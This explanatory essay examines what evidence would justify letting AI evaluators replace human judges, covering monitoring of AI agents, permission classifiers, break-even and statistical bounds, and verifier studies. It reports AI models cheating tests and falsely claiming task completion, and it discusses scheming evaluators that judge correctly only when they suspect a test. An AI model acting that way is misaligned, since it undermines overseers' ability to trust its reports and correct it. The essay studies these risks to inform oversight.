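# What evidence would justify handing a category of judgment from humans to AI evaluators

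## What is handed over when an AI evaluator replaces human judges?

An AI evaluator is an AI system, usually a large language model, that judges or scores work or conduct. AI evaluators grade exam answers, review computer code, score the output of other AI systems and monitor AI agents for misbehaviour. Judgment is handed over when the evaluator's verdict takes effect without a human judging the same case. Sometimes people give up only the work of judging. In other cases they also give up the last chance to notice an error, or some of their authority over what counts as a right answer. Handing over judgment in those cases requires correspondingly stronger evidence.

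The shift from human judges to AI evaluators is well under way in AI training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers moved from people who judge each response to reusable evaluators. In mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests. For open-ended work, which can't be checked this way, developers use learned scoring models, rubrics and language models that act as judges. Yang and colleagues point out that the resulting scores remain proxies for what developers want. They arrange these approaches in five levels, from case-by-case human judgment to a loop in which models, tasks and rewards develop together. The levels track how much continuing work people still do. Yang and colleagues state explicitly that the levels do not measure reliability, and a developer can move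 up them without its evaluators getting any better.

### From instructions to verdict

To have a language model grade an essay from a bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, the operator gives it instructions (grade this essay, explain the grade, finish with a number), a rubric that lists what earns points, and the case itself, which includes the exam question, the candidate's essay and perhaps a sample answer. The model writes its reasoning and then a grade. Ordinary software extracts the grade and enters it in the candidate's record. A reward model, which developers train to reproduce human preferences, takes in the case and outputs only a number, without written reasoning.

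Changing the rubric, the model version or the selection of material can change the verdicts. A good record is therefore evidence about the combination of all three, and an operator who changes one has to work out how much of the record still applies.

A judgment also belongs to a category, meaning a kind of case to which judges apply one common standard. One such category is whether a code change is fit to merge into the shared version of a program, on which everyone else builds. Another is what grade a bar-exam essay deserves (researchers have already tried AI graders on Thailand's exam). A third, from AI safety research, is how strongly an experiment shows that a model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim). *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a version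 of this judgment. Researchers experiment on a model they built for study, and someone must then decide how much the result reveals about a different, newer model. If that person gets it wrong, every safety assessment that cites the experiment may be worthless.

How a category is defined affects what an evaluator's record shows. If a company groups spelling corrections with changes to its login system, its evaluator will earn a good record almost entirely on spelling corrections. A category can also include judgments that are easy to miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system attacks a model to expose its flaws. This seemingly well-defined job involves choosing which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Such hidden judgments complicate deferring to AI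 systems task by task, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would, because the person who delegates a task may not notice the judgments that go with it.

### Degrees of handover

In the weakest arrangement, the evaluator only advises. For example, it comments on a code change, and a human reviewer who has read the code decides. In a stronger arrangement, the evaluator gives a first verdict, and a person reviews every case and can overrule it. In a third, the evaluator's approval merges the code, and people later judge a random sample of cases from scratch. In the strongest, the evaluator's verdict is final and nobody audits it, so people learn of a mistake only when something breaks. Only the last two are strictly handovers, because in the first two a human still judges every case.

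A reviewer who approves everything has handed over the judgment, even if the procedure still requires human review. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people who must review large quantities of AI-generated work come under pressure to go fast, which makes them more likely to miss mistakes. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had a reason to speed up review, because human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

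Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is an example of a far-reaching handover. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month, or more than 21,000 in total. The monitoring system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and humans see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000.

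A reviewer can learn from those 50 top-ranked cases how often the monitor's strongest alarms are justified, but the review isn't an audit because it doesn't show what the monitor misses. Finding that out requires a random sample of the transcripts that raised no alarm, and the sample must be large if serious misconduct is rare.

### What makes a verdict right

If an evaluator approves a code change and the program crashes an hour later, the crash shows that the approval was wrong. When outside facts settle verdicts this quickly, the natural evidence is a count of right and wrong verdicts, and expert agreement isn't needed. The count should separate false approvals from false rejections because they seldom do equal harm.

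Whether a model is scheming is also a matter of fact, but people may learn the answer late or only through great harm, and there may be no safe way to find out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot deploy an advanced model where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests or measurements of the model's internal activity, and judge how much these signs are worth. Evidence about how well an AI evaluator makes such judgments has to be indirect as well. It might come from old cases whose outcomes are now known, or from proxy tasks, which are checkable tasks that stand in for the one nobody can check. Agreement with experts is also evidence, but it is limited because the experts are guessing at the same hidden fact.

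For some judgments, the human verdict is part of what makes an answer right. If the question is what compromise a community would accept, the right answer depends largely on what its members would accept after consideration, so agreement with them is direct evidence that an evaluator is right. The dispute is then about which people count and how much they should know before anyone asks them.

A similar division appears in Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, with some mathematics behind it. Majumdar considers tasks in which a model must produce an output Y from an input X and defines a reliability ceiling

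R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the target output, which measures our uncertainty about it before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The fraction that remains, 1 − R*, consists of a resolvable gap, which more context would close, and a subjective gap, which no context would close because the missing information has no fixed value. Formal proofs have neither gap. Medical diagnosis has a resolvable gap, since more tests can help, and creative writing has a subjective one.

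Majumdar writes about models that generate text, but a grade is an output too. In an invented example, an essay could receive any of four grades with equal probability, so H(Y) is two bits. The essay and the rubric together leave half a bit of uncertainty about which grade an examiner will give. The ceiling is therefore 1.5/2, or 0.75, so no evaluator, however capable, can extract more than three quarters of the information in that examiner's grade from the essay and the rubric alone. If the exam board's past marking decisions would remove another 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the resolvable gap is 0.1 and the subjective gap is 0.15. Some of the disagreement between an AI grader and an examiner is then due to the examiner's own variability and should not be counted as the AI's error.

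The scheme ignores the time and risk involved in resolving a question. Whether a model is scheming would presumably count as resolvable, since a fact exists, but that doesn't help someone who must decide this month and has no safe way to find out.

Real categories of judgment mix these relations. Tests can show within minutes that a code change breaks something, but reviewers have to wait until next year to learn whether it makes that year's work harder, and the maintainers decide whether it suits the house style. A grader of a bar-exam essay can look up whether a statute contains what the candidate claims, but the credit due to a clever argument for the wrong conclusion depends on the board's standard. An evaluator's developers will be tempted to measure accuracy only on the part that can be checked quickly and report it as accuracy on the whole category.

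### When the human judges are the weak point

Judgments differ in how the verdict relates to the truth and, separately, in how well people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

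If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the third running example belongs here. Merging code and grading essays are harder to classify. Running a test suite is a crisp task, but judging the design of a large program can be fuzzy, and people may or may not be good at it.

This definition is hard to apply, because knowing that human judgment on a question is systematically flawed seems to require a better source of answers, and these are the questions for which none is available. Bowkis and colleagues argue from the history of science instead. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and then special relativity discredited the idea. Physics recovered because researchers could test their ideas, fail and try again, but a field that deploys a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment may not get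 a second attempt. This is a good reason to expect some flawed judgments in safety research, though it does not identify which of today's judgments are flawed. It also weakens the case for keeping humans in charge by default, because any flaws in their judgment exist whether or not an AI system takes over.

Where human opinion is part of what makes an answer right, it makes less sense to call human judgment systematically flawed. People can be wrong about what they would accept if they were better informed, but anyone who claims they are wrong about what they accept after full reflection needs to explain what makes an answer right.

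### Inability, bias and strategy

An evaluator may approve a broken code change because it cannot follow the program. A test set with hard enough cases will expose this inability. The evaluator may also approve the change because its training has led it to favor confident explanations and tidy formatting. This is systematic bias, meaning that the errors lean in one direction. A larger test set helps only if the reference verdicts, which the testers treat as correct, do not lean the same way. Bowkis and colleagues expect this bias wherever developers train on human approval, because the mistakes that survive such training resemble the ones people miss.

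Strategy is a separate problem because a scheming evaluator could recognise the broken change and approve it anyway to serve a hidden aim. It could also judge correctly whenever it suspected a test, so even a long run of correct verdicts can't rule out scheming unless there is some reason to think the evaluator couldn't tell the test from real use.

Behaviour alone does not always reveal which of these is at work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own 2026 reports showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These models were doing work rather than judging it, and they may have learnt only that appearing to succeed is rewarded. Bowkis and colleagues do not count such isolated cheating as scheming. Their case against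 a hasty handover assumes that the AI systems are not scheming, because undetected systematic errors would be enough to produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has already handed its own models the judgment of how much of its research they do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced the company's R&D Automation Index, with ratings made by those models. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a piece of work, to level 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26%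 of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presented the number as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the number rests on many fuzzy verdicts. Records show who wrote which file, but whether Claude did "most" of a task when a researcher supplied the idea and rejected two attempts depends on how a rater reads the scale. A rater would raise the number by overvaluing visible output relative to direction, or lower it by giving humans credit out of habit. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

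Surveying staff is not obviously better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that drew on a survey of how employees used the company's model. METR concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk and objected to the survey's sample size, question granularity and framing. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

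Outside scrutiny has only partly helped so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers must take much of the basis for them on trust.

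Someone could check the index directly by drawing pieces of work at random and asking both the staff who did them and outsiders with access to the logs to rate each one without seeing the model's rating. They could then publish how often these ratings match the model's and in which direction they differ. Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators who will monitor metrics like this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so there should be an opportunity to run this check.

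Four kinds of evidence could be relevant to handing a judgment to an AI evaluator. They are the evaluator's record on tasks whose answers can be checked, its agreement with panels of human experts, how reliable its verdicts are on unfamiliar cases and on work designed to win its approval, and what researchers find when they examine its internal workings.

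## How good must the AI evaluator be, and compared with what?

This evidence can justify a handover only once someone has decided how good the evaluator must be. Because the humans it would replace also make mistakes, it should be compared with what would happen to the same cases without it, rather than with perfection. The people available might review those cases under their real workload, or the best experts might review them with ample time, but often nobody would review them at all.

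### Tired reviewers, careful experts or nobody

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users soon click "approve" without paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on several plans, so an AI classifier now decides whether most actions go ahead.

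Anthropic supported the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. The researchers inserted one dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, into each coding session. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), according to the developer website Hyrax. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

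This is strong evidence that the classifier beats tired people at this task, but much weaker evidence that it beats people who are paying attention. It also comes from the company that sells the product, and paid testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts, though they may also reject plans for reasons of taste. Users might give better answers if the tool asked fewer questions. An organisation that wants a handover can make its human reviewers look bad by overloading them, so a fair human baseline is the best human review process that the organisation would pay for.

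Some users switch the prompts off, so for them the alternative to the classifier is no judgment at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that, compared with this, the classifier reduces the risk but may still allow some dangerous actions, and the company still recommends working in isolated environments. The same low baseline applies to the tens of thousands of flagged transcripts that no human at Anthropic reads each week. An evaluator that catches anything there is an improvement, unless people drop other precautions because they think the evaluator is enough.

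Experts with ample time are the right comparison when a decision is rare and important enough that someone would actually convene them. Deciding whether an experiment shows that a model isn't scheming is probably one such case. But careful experts are inconsistent too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, which the projects had merged years before, although on average they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being fit to merge. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use, and the issues were old, so 68% may understate how consistent they are in ordinary work.

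METR therefore scored AI-written changes against 68% rather than 100%. The same adjustment makes sense for an AI reviewer, since one that accepted 68% of the old changes would accept them as often as the maintainers did. But the projects had merged all of those changes, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. So the test also needs changes that deserved rejection.

### Greenblatt's standard for deference

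Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026) proposes a standard for much larger handovers, in which people might let AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. This work goes well beyond giving verdicts, but it includes many judgments that nobody can check.

Greenblatt's baseline target for alignment is a situation as acceptable as having a group of relatively virtuous safety researchers do the work, and he suggests imagining them as a diverse group of emulated human minds. For ability, he thinks a reasonable target is AIs that are competitive with top human experts in safety research and judgment, and that apply themselves about as much as those experts would. The AIs would have to stay that way through the equivalent of decades of work while accepting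 correction and shutdown. He admits that nobody really knows what level is enough.

A common objection is that safety researchers disagree massively, so there is little hope of AI systems getting the difficult questions right. Greenblatt replies that human researchers would bring the same disagreements to the work, so the objection only favours plans that don't depend on them. He concedes that the disagreements could still mean the absolute risk is high.

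He also allows for deferring to AI on only some tasks. If AI systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, humans could keep making the strategic choices until later systems were good enough. A company that wants to hand over code review therefore doesn't have to show that its evaluator could run a safety programme.

Meeting the target doesn't settle whether to defer. Greenblatt thinks that depends on the alternatives, and he describes an "indifference point" at which deferring looks as good as carrying on without it. As time runs out, deferring at this point can become extremely risky. With little enough time left, he thinks it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. So deferring can be better than the alternative and still be far from safe. A developer that puts itself under time pressure lowers its bar for handing over judgment, as an overloaded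 review team does.

### When does a handover pay?

For ordinary judgments, a simple calculation can replace much of this argument. Suppose a human verdict costs c_H and is wrong with probability e_H, an AI verdict costs c_A and is wrong with probability e_A, and each error causes an average loss of L. The expected cost of a case is c_H + e_H × L with the human and c_A + e_A × L with the AI. The AI is cheaper when

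(e_A − e_H) × L < c_H − c_A.

In words, handover pays when the added error rate times the loss per error is below the saving per verdict.

Suppose a human verdict costs $20 and is wrong 2% of the time, while an AI verdict costs $0.10 and is wrong 3% of the time. The AI saves $19.90 per case but adds an average of one error per 100 cases, so it costs less overall only if each error costs less than $1,990 (19.90 / 0.01). If an error costs $500, the expected cost per case is $30 with the human and $15.10 with the AI. If an error costs $10,000, the expected cost is $220 with the human and $300.10 with the AI, so the human is the better choice.

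The 3% should be the highest error rate consistent with the evidence, not the best guess. If the test results only rule out rates above 4%, the break-even loss falls to $995. Dividing the saving by the loss per error also gives a margin for a non-inferiority test, which checks that a replacement is worse than the original by no more than a preset amount. If the AI errs less often than the human, as the classifier apparently does with permission prompts, it is the better choice however large the loss per error is.

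A single error rate can still mislead. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) gives results from the company's spring tests, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions and allowed 17% of risky ones. Suppose one action in a thousand is risky. Among a million actions, the classifier would allow 170 of the 1,000 risky ones and block 3,996 of the 999,000 safe ones, making 4,166 errors in all. A program that approved everything would make only 1,000 errors, so its overall error rate would be lower. But if a needless block costs $1 and allowing a risky action costs $100, the classifier's errors would cost about $21,000, while approving everything would cost $100,000.

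The break-even rule therefore needs two terms. If a fraction p of cases deserve rejection, the left side becomes p × (added rate of wrong approvals) × (loss from each) + (1 − p) × (added rate of wrong rejections) × (loss from each). The statistical method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise includes separate true and false positive rates for an AI judge, and an extended version lets those rates vary by type of output. The rates can vary a great deal. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios.

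Irreversible losses should be left out of both terms. Averaging works when savings on many cases can make up for losses on a few, but no later savings can make up for releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. For such errors, it makes more sense to limit the chance that even one occurs during the whole period of use. If each of k independent verdicts has a probability q of being such an error, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 0.1%, it reaches 63% after 1,000 verdicts. Cheap verdicts make this problem worse because people will ask for more of them.

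### How many cases does the claim need?

An evaluator with a true error rate e gets n independent cases all right with probability (1 − e)^n. When this probability is below 5%, statisticians treat an error rate that high as implausible for an evaluator that made no errors. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 gives e ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. With no errors, 300 cases support the claim that the error rate is at most about 1%, and 3,000 cases support 0.1%, both at 95% confidence. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

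The cases have to be independent and representative of the work the evaluator will do. Three hundred code changes that all fix the same bug in different files are closer to one case. Testers can measure wrong approvals only on cases that deserve rejection. If one action in a thousand is risky, a random sample must contain about 300,000 actions to include 300 risky ones. Testers therefore plant dangerous commands, though the result then depends on whether the planted commands resemble real ones.

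When errors are severe, the number of test cases needed quickly becomes impractical. To keep the chance of an irreversible error below 1% over 10,000 verdicts, the rate of such errors must be about one in a million. Showing this by counting errors alone would take three million cases without an irreversible error.

### When the reference verdicts are wrong

The 3/n bound assumes that the testers know the right answers. Suppose 3% of their reference verdicts are wrong and nobody knows which ones. An evaluator that agrees with every reference verdict is then wrong on 3% of the cases, and a perfect evaluator appears to be wrong on 3%. If the only possible verdicts are approve and reject, an evaluator that disagrees with 3% of the reference verdicts might be perfect, or it might be wrong 6% of the time, if it repeats all the reference mistakes and adds as many of its own.

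If the reference verdicts are wrong at rate r and the evaluator disagrees with them at rate d, its true error rate could be as high as d + r. Here r is 3%, so even an evaluator that never disagreed with the references could have an error rate of 3%, and testing more cases wouldn't lower that limit. In the $20 example, nobody could use these references to show that the AI had matched the human error rate of 2%.

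Benchmarks have this problem too. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, were flawed, and later audits found more. Testers often respond by re-examining the cases where the evaluator and the reference disagree. This catches some mistakes but misses every one that the two share. To estimate the number of shared mistakes, experts must also re-examine a random sample of the cases where the evaluator and the reference agree, with enough time and information to do better than the original judges.

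### The Verification Tax

Good evaluators are hard to audit partly because their errors are rare. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analyzes a version of this problem for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated AI code reviewer should be right about 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. Calibration matters for handovers in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person.

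Wang considers a model with error rate ε and an auditor who has m randomly drawn cases with known answers. The auditor wants to estimate the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the worst case, even the best method has an error of the order of

(Lε / m)^(1/3),

ignoring a logarithmic factor. L (which here isn't the loss per error) limits how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, an auditor needs eight times as many cases to halve the error. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Wang calculates that calibration differences below about 0.028 are too small to detect for a model that errs 16% of the time. For accuracy the figure is only 0.006.

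Wang summarises the result as better models being harder to audit, which is true only relative to their error rate. With a fixed number of cases, the limit falls as errors become rarer, but an auditor of a better model usually wants a more precise answer. Setting the limit equal to ε gives m ≈ L/ε², so an error rate ten times lower requires a hundred times as many cases. Merely detecting a calibration gap as large as the error rate takes around 1/ε cases, which is similar to what the 3/n bound implies. Auditors who can choose which confidence levels to test also need only 1/ε cases, up to a constant, to measure the gap to within ε.

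These limits assume the least favourable pattern of miscalibration that L permits, and the proof of the cube-root limit also assumes that the model's confidence scores cluster near 1 − ε. An auditor with good reason to expect a simple pattern, such as the same overconfidence everywhere, could use far fewer cases. The cube-root limit applies to calibration, so it doesn't affect an ordinary count of right and wrong verdicts, which measures accuracy.

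Wang also proves a limit on how well an AI judge can estimate the accuracy of a model's confidence without any true answers. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two worlds, one where its confidence is accurate and one where it is off by δ. A judge given only the questions and answers has identical data in both worlds, so it must estimate the same error in both, and that estimate is wrong by at least δ/2 in one of them. If δ can be as large as 1, the judge's worst-case error is at least 1/2, however capable it is and however many cases it sees.

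The argument is sound, but its worst case is extreme. A gap of 1 means that a model is completely certain and always wrong, or the reverse. The theorem also assumes that nothing connects the judge's opinion with the truth. A judge that can redo a calculation has such a connection, and tests against known answers can show how reliable the judge is. The theorem means that AI judges need those tests, but they can still be useful. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue similarly that checking a model's answers against each other measures its internal state rather than the truth, because every answer may repeat an error the model learnt in training.

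Even a small labelled set helps a lot in correcting for an AI judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses one to estimate how often the judge correctly and wrongly passes an output. It then corrects the judge's verdicts on a much larger unlabelled set and limits the chance of a false positive in the final statistical test. The correction is reliable only if the judge behaves the same way on both sets.

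### Accountability and legitimacy

Some objections to handing over judgment would remain even if the AI evaluator had no measurable errors. The programmer Simon Willison says that when another team gives him a service that resizes images, he reads the documentation and starts using it, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. He has begun to treat AI coding agents the same way, but this still makes him uncomfortable because people are accountable for what they do and a team can build a reputation.

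Auditors of software companies address this concern more formally, through traceability. Randall explains in *Someone still has to sign it* that traceability requires one named identity on a code change and a different one on its approval. Agents that make changes through a shared account, with nobody answerable for them, fail this requirement however good the code is. If a bad change then wipes a customer's data, nobody has to explain the decision to the customer or put it right.

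A person can be responsible for verdicts without making each one. A chief examiner already answers for grades that other people gave. Similarly, a named person could answer for an AI evaluator if that person sets its rubric, orders audits, handles appeals and can switch it off. Someone without those powers could be blamed for the evaluator's mistakes but couldn't prevent or correct them. Requiring a human to approve every case doesn't guarantee real responsibility. The testers in Anthropic's study had to approve each command, and most of them let the dangerous one through.

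Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide. A candidate who fails the bar exam could accept that the AI grader is more accurate than the examiners and still object that nobody with the right to do so authorized it to decide who may practise law. Better test results don't resolve that objection. It might be resolved if the exam board approved the grader under public rules, especially if candidates can appeal to a person. But some decisions may belong with people however accurate the AI is. Even under full deference, Greenblatt wants humans to stay in control of long-run decisions that depend heavily on values, such as how Earth should be governed.

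## What does a good record on checkable tasks show?

The most direct evidence that an evaluator is good enough is a record of its past verdicts alongside independently established answers. Only checkable tasks can provide such a record, and its value depends on where the answers came from.

### Three ways to check a verdict

Software can check some verdicts. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified, for example, comes from a bug that programmers have already fixed. One set of tests fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone, and another checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. After an AI reviewer approves or rejects a proposed fix, the tests show whether its verdict was right. No expert has to judge each case, so such records can grow very large.

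Forecasts can be checked against later events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a question from July 1, 2026, on whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The Office for National Statistics published the answer on August 13. AI systems now have strong records on such questions. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that AI systems reached parity with the best human forecasters on its own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable" and likens the tournament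 wins to exhibition results. A test with few questions would fail to distinguish almost any two forecasters, so showing that AI forecasters are as good as the best humans requires a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any shortfall is smaller than a set margin.

The remaining option is to compare a verdict that takes few resources with one that takes more. A program can simulate a robot's attempt at a task and predict whether it will succeed, and engineers can then run the real robot. A bar-exam board can have a senior examiner spend an hour on an essay that the AI graded in seconds. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 verifiers, which are systems that score how well a robot did, and found that as verdicts take fewer resources and come earlier and more often, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the robot did the task. People therefore still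 need the more resource-intensive verdicts to find out how far to trust the others.

### What the record should include

A useful record gives separate rates for wrong approvals and wrong rejections. If the evaluator states its confidence, the record should also cover calibration.

An evaluator can score well on accuracy and still be overconfident. Suppose it gives 50 events a 99% chance and another 50 a 1% chance, and 45 of the first group and five of the second happen. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. This evaluator scores about 0.098, much better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every event a 50% chance. But the events it gave a 99% chance happened only 90% of the time. Giving probabilities of 90% and 10% instead would have improved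 its score only slightly, to 0.090.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* therefore reports calibration separately, using the expected calibration error. This measure groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gaps between each group's probability and how often its events happened. The error is 0.09 for the overconfident evaluator and zero for the one that says 90% and 10%. An organisation that let the overconfident evaluator decide alone whenever it was 99% sure would expect one error in 100 cases and get ten. Good calibration isn't enough either, because an evaluator that answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated here but useless.

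The record should also include the number of independent cases, since even a perfect score on n of them leaves room for an error rate of about 3/n. It should leave out cases the evaluator saw in training, because it may be recalling those answers. Forecasts about the future avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, as Metaculus (2026) points out about its own benchmark. Testers who use past questions have to check when each answer became public. In the UK growth example, the quarter had ended by July 1, but the estimate hadn't come out.

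Finally, the testers should finalize the test set before they see any results on it. Suppose a developer tries 150 versions of an evaluator that are all equally good, and chance moves each measured score by about two percentage points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring version will look about five points better than it is. Scoring it again on a fresh test set removes this advantage. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models with outside forecasts, used a fresh test set. Development stopped at the end of 2025, and the final evaluation used questions from February 26, 2026 onwards, with no events shared between the two. The researchers also decided beforehand how small an improvement would be too small to matter.

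### The Universal Verifier

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on their AI evaluator, the Universal Verifier. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates websites by clicking and typing, for example to book a table. The Universal Verifier reads the task, the agent's actions and its screenshots, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

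The verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone, so it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, which helps it catch a failure that was visible only briefly in a long session. It also looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. It produces a score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for its work and still fail on the outcome.

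The researchers compared the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts on agent runs with human ones. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people judging each run. The researchers also tested two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, each with its original language model and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

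| Verifier and model | In-house set: kappa | Failures approved | Successes rejected | Outside set: kappa | Failures approved | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
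| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and approves the fewest failures on both sets. However, much of the reduction in approved failures compared with the original versions comes from its newer model. Giving WebVoyager the same model cut its rate of approved failures on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, but also made it reject many more successes. Rosset and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to their design, and the kappa figures support this.

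The outside set is better evidence because the researchers developed the verifier on the in-house set, over 32 experiments. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 outside runs succeeded. The verifier approved about 12 of those and about seven of the 89 failures, so more than a third of its approvals were wrong even though it approved only 8% of failures. The share of wrong approvals matters to anyone who wants to act on them, and it depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the verifier.

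Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since its kappa on the outside set is 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. But the annotators judged each run twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then with it. In the paper's analysis, their agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 once they had seen its verdict. Before seeing it, they agreed with each other at 0.57, so the claim looks weaker when the human verdicts are independent. The annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure after the verifier flagged something they had missed. The verifier may well have been right in those cases, but agreement that it helped to produce shouldn't count as an independent check on it.

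### Testing the answer key

A mechanical check can't be persuaded, but it may contain mistakes made by the person who wrote it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by giving the official marking programs of several benchmarks work whose correctness was already known. A sound program should pass the known solution and fail a submission that does nothing. It should also fail a near miss, made by removing one necessary step from the solution, and pass an equivalent solution, made by adding something harmless, such as looking up a record without changing it. On some benchmarks, the researchers also deleted checks from the marking program to see whether their test cases would detect the deletion. They ran everything three times and resolved mismatches by hand, since either the test case or the program could be wrong.

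The official programs had many defects, and most made them too lenient:

- τ²-bench tests customer-service agents. On 33 of its 146 airline and banking tasks, the program accepted at least one near miss. On another 23, an agent that did nothing got full marks.
- DeepSWE tests programming. On 36 of 106 tasks, a solution with a chunk of its code missing still got full marks.
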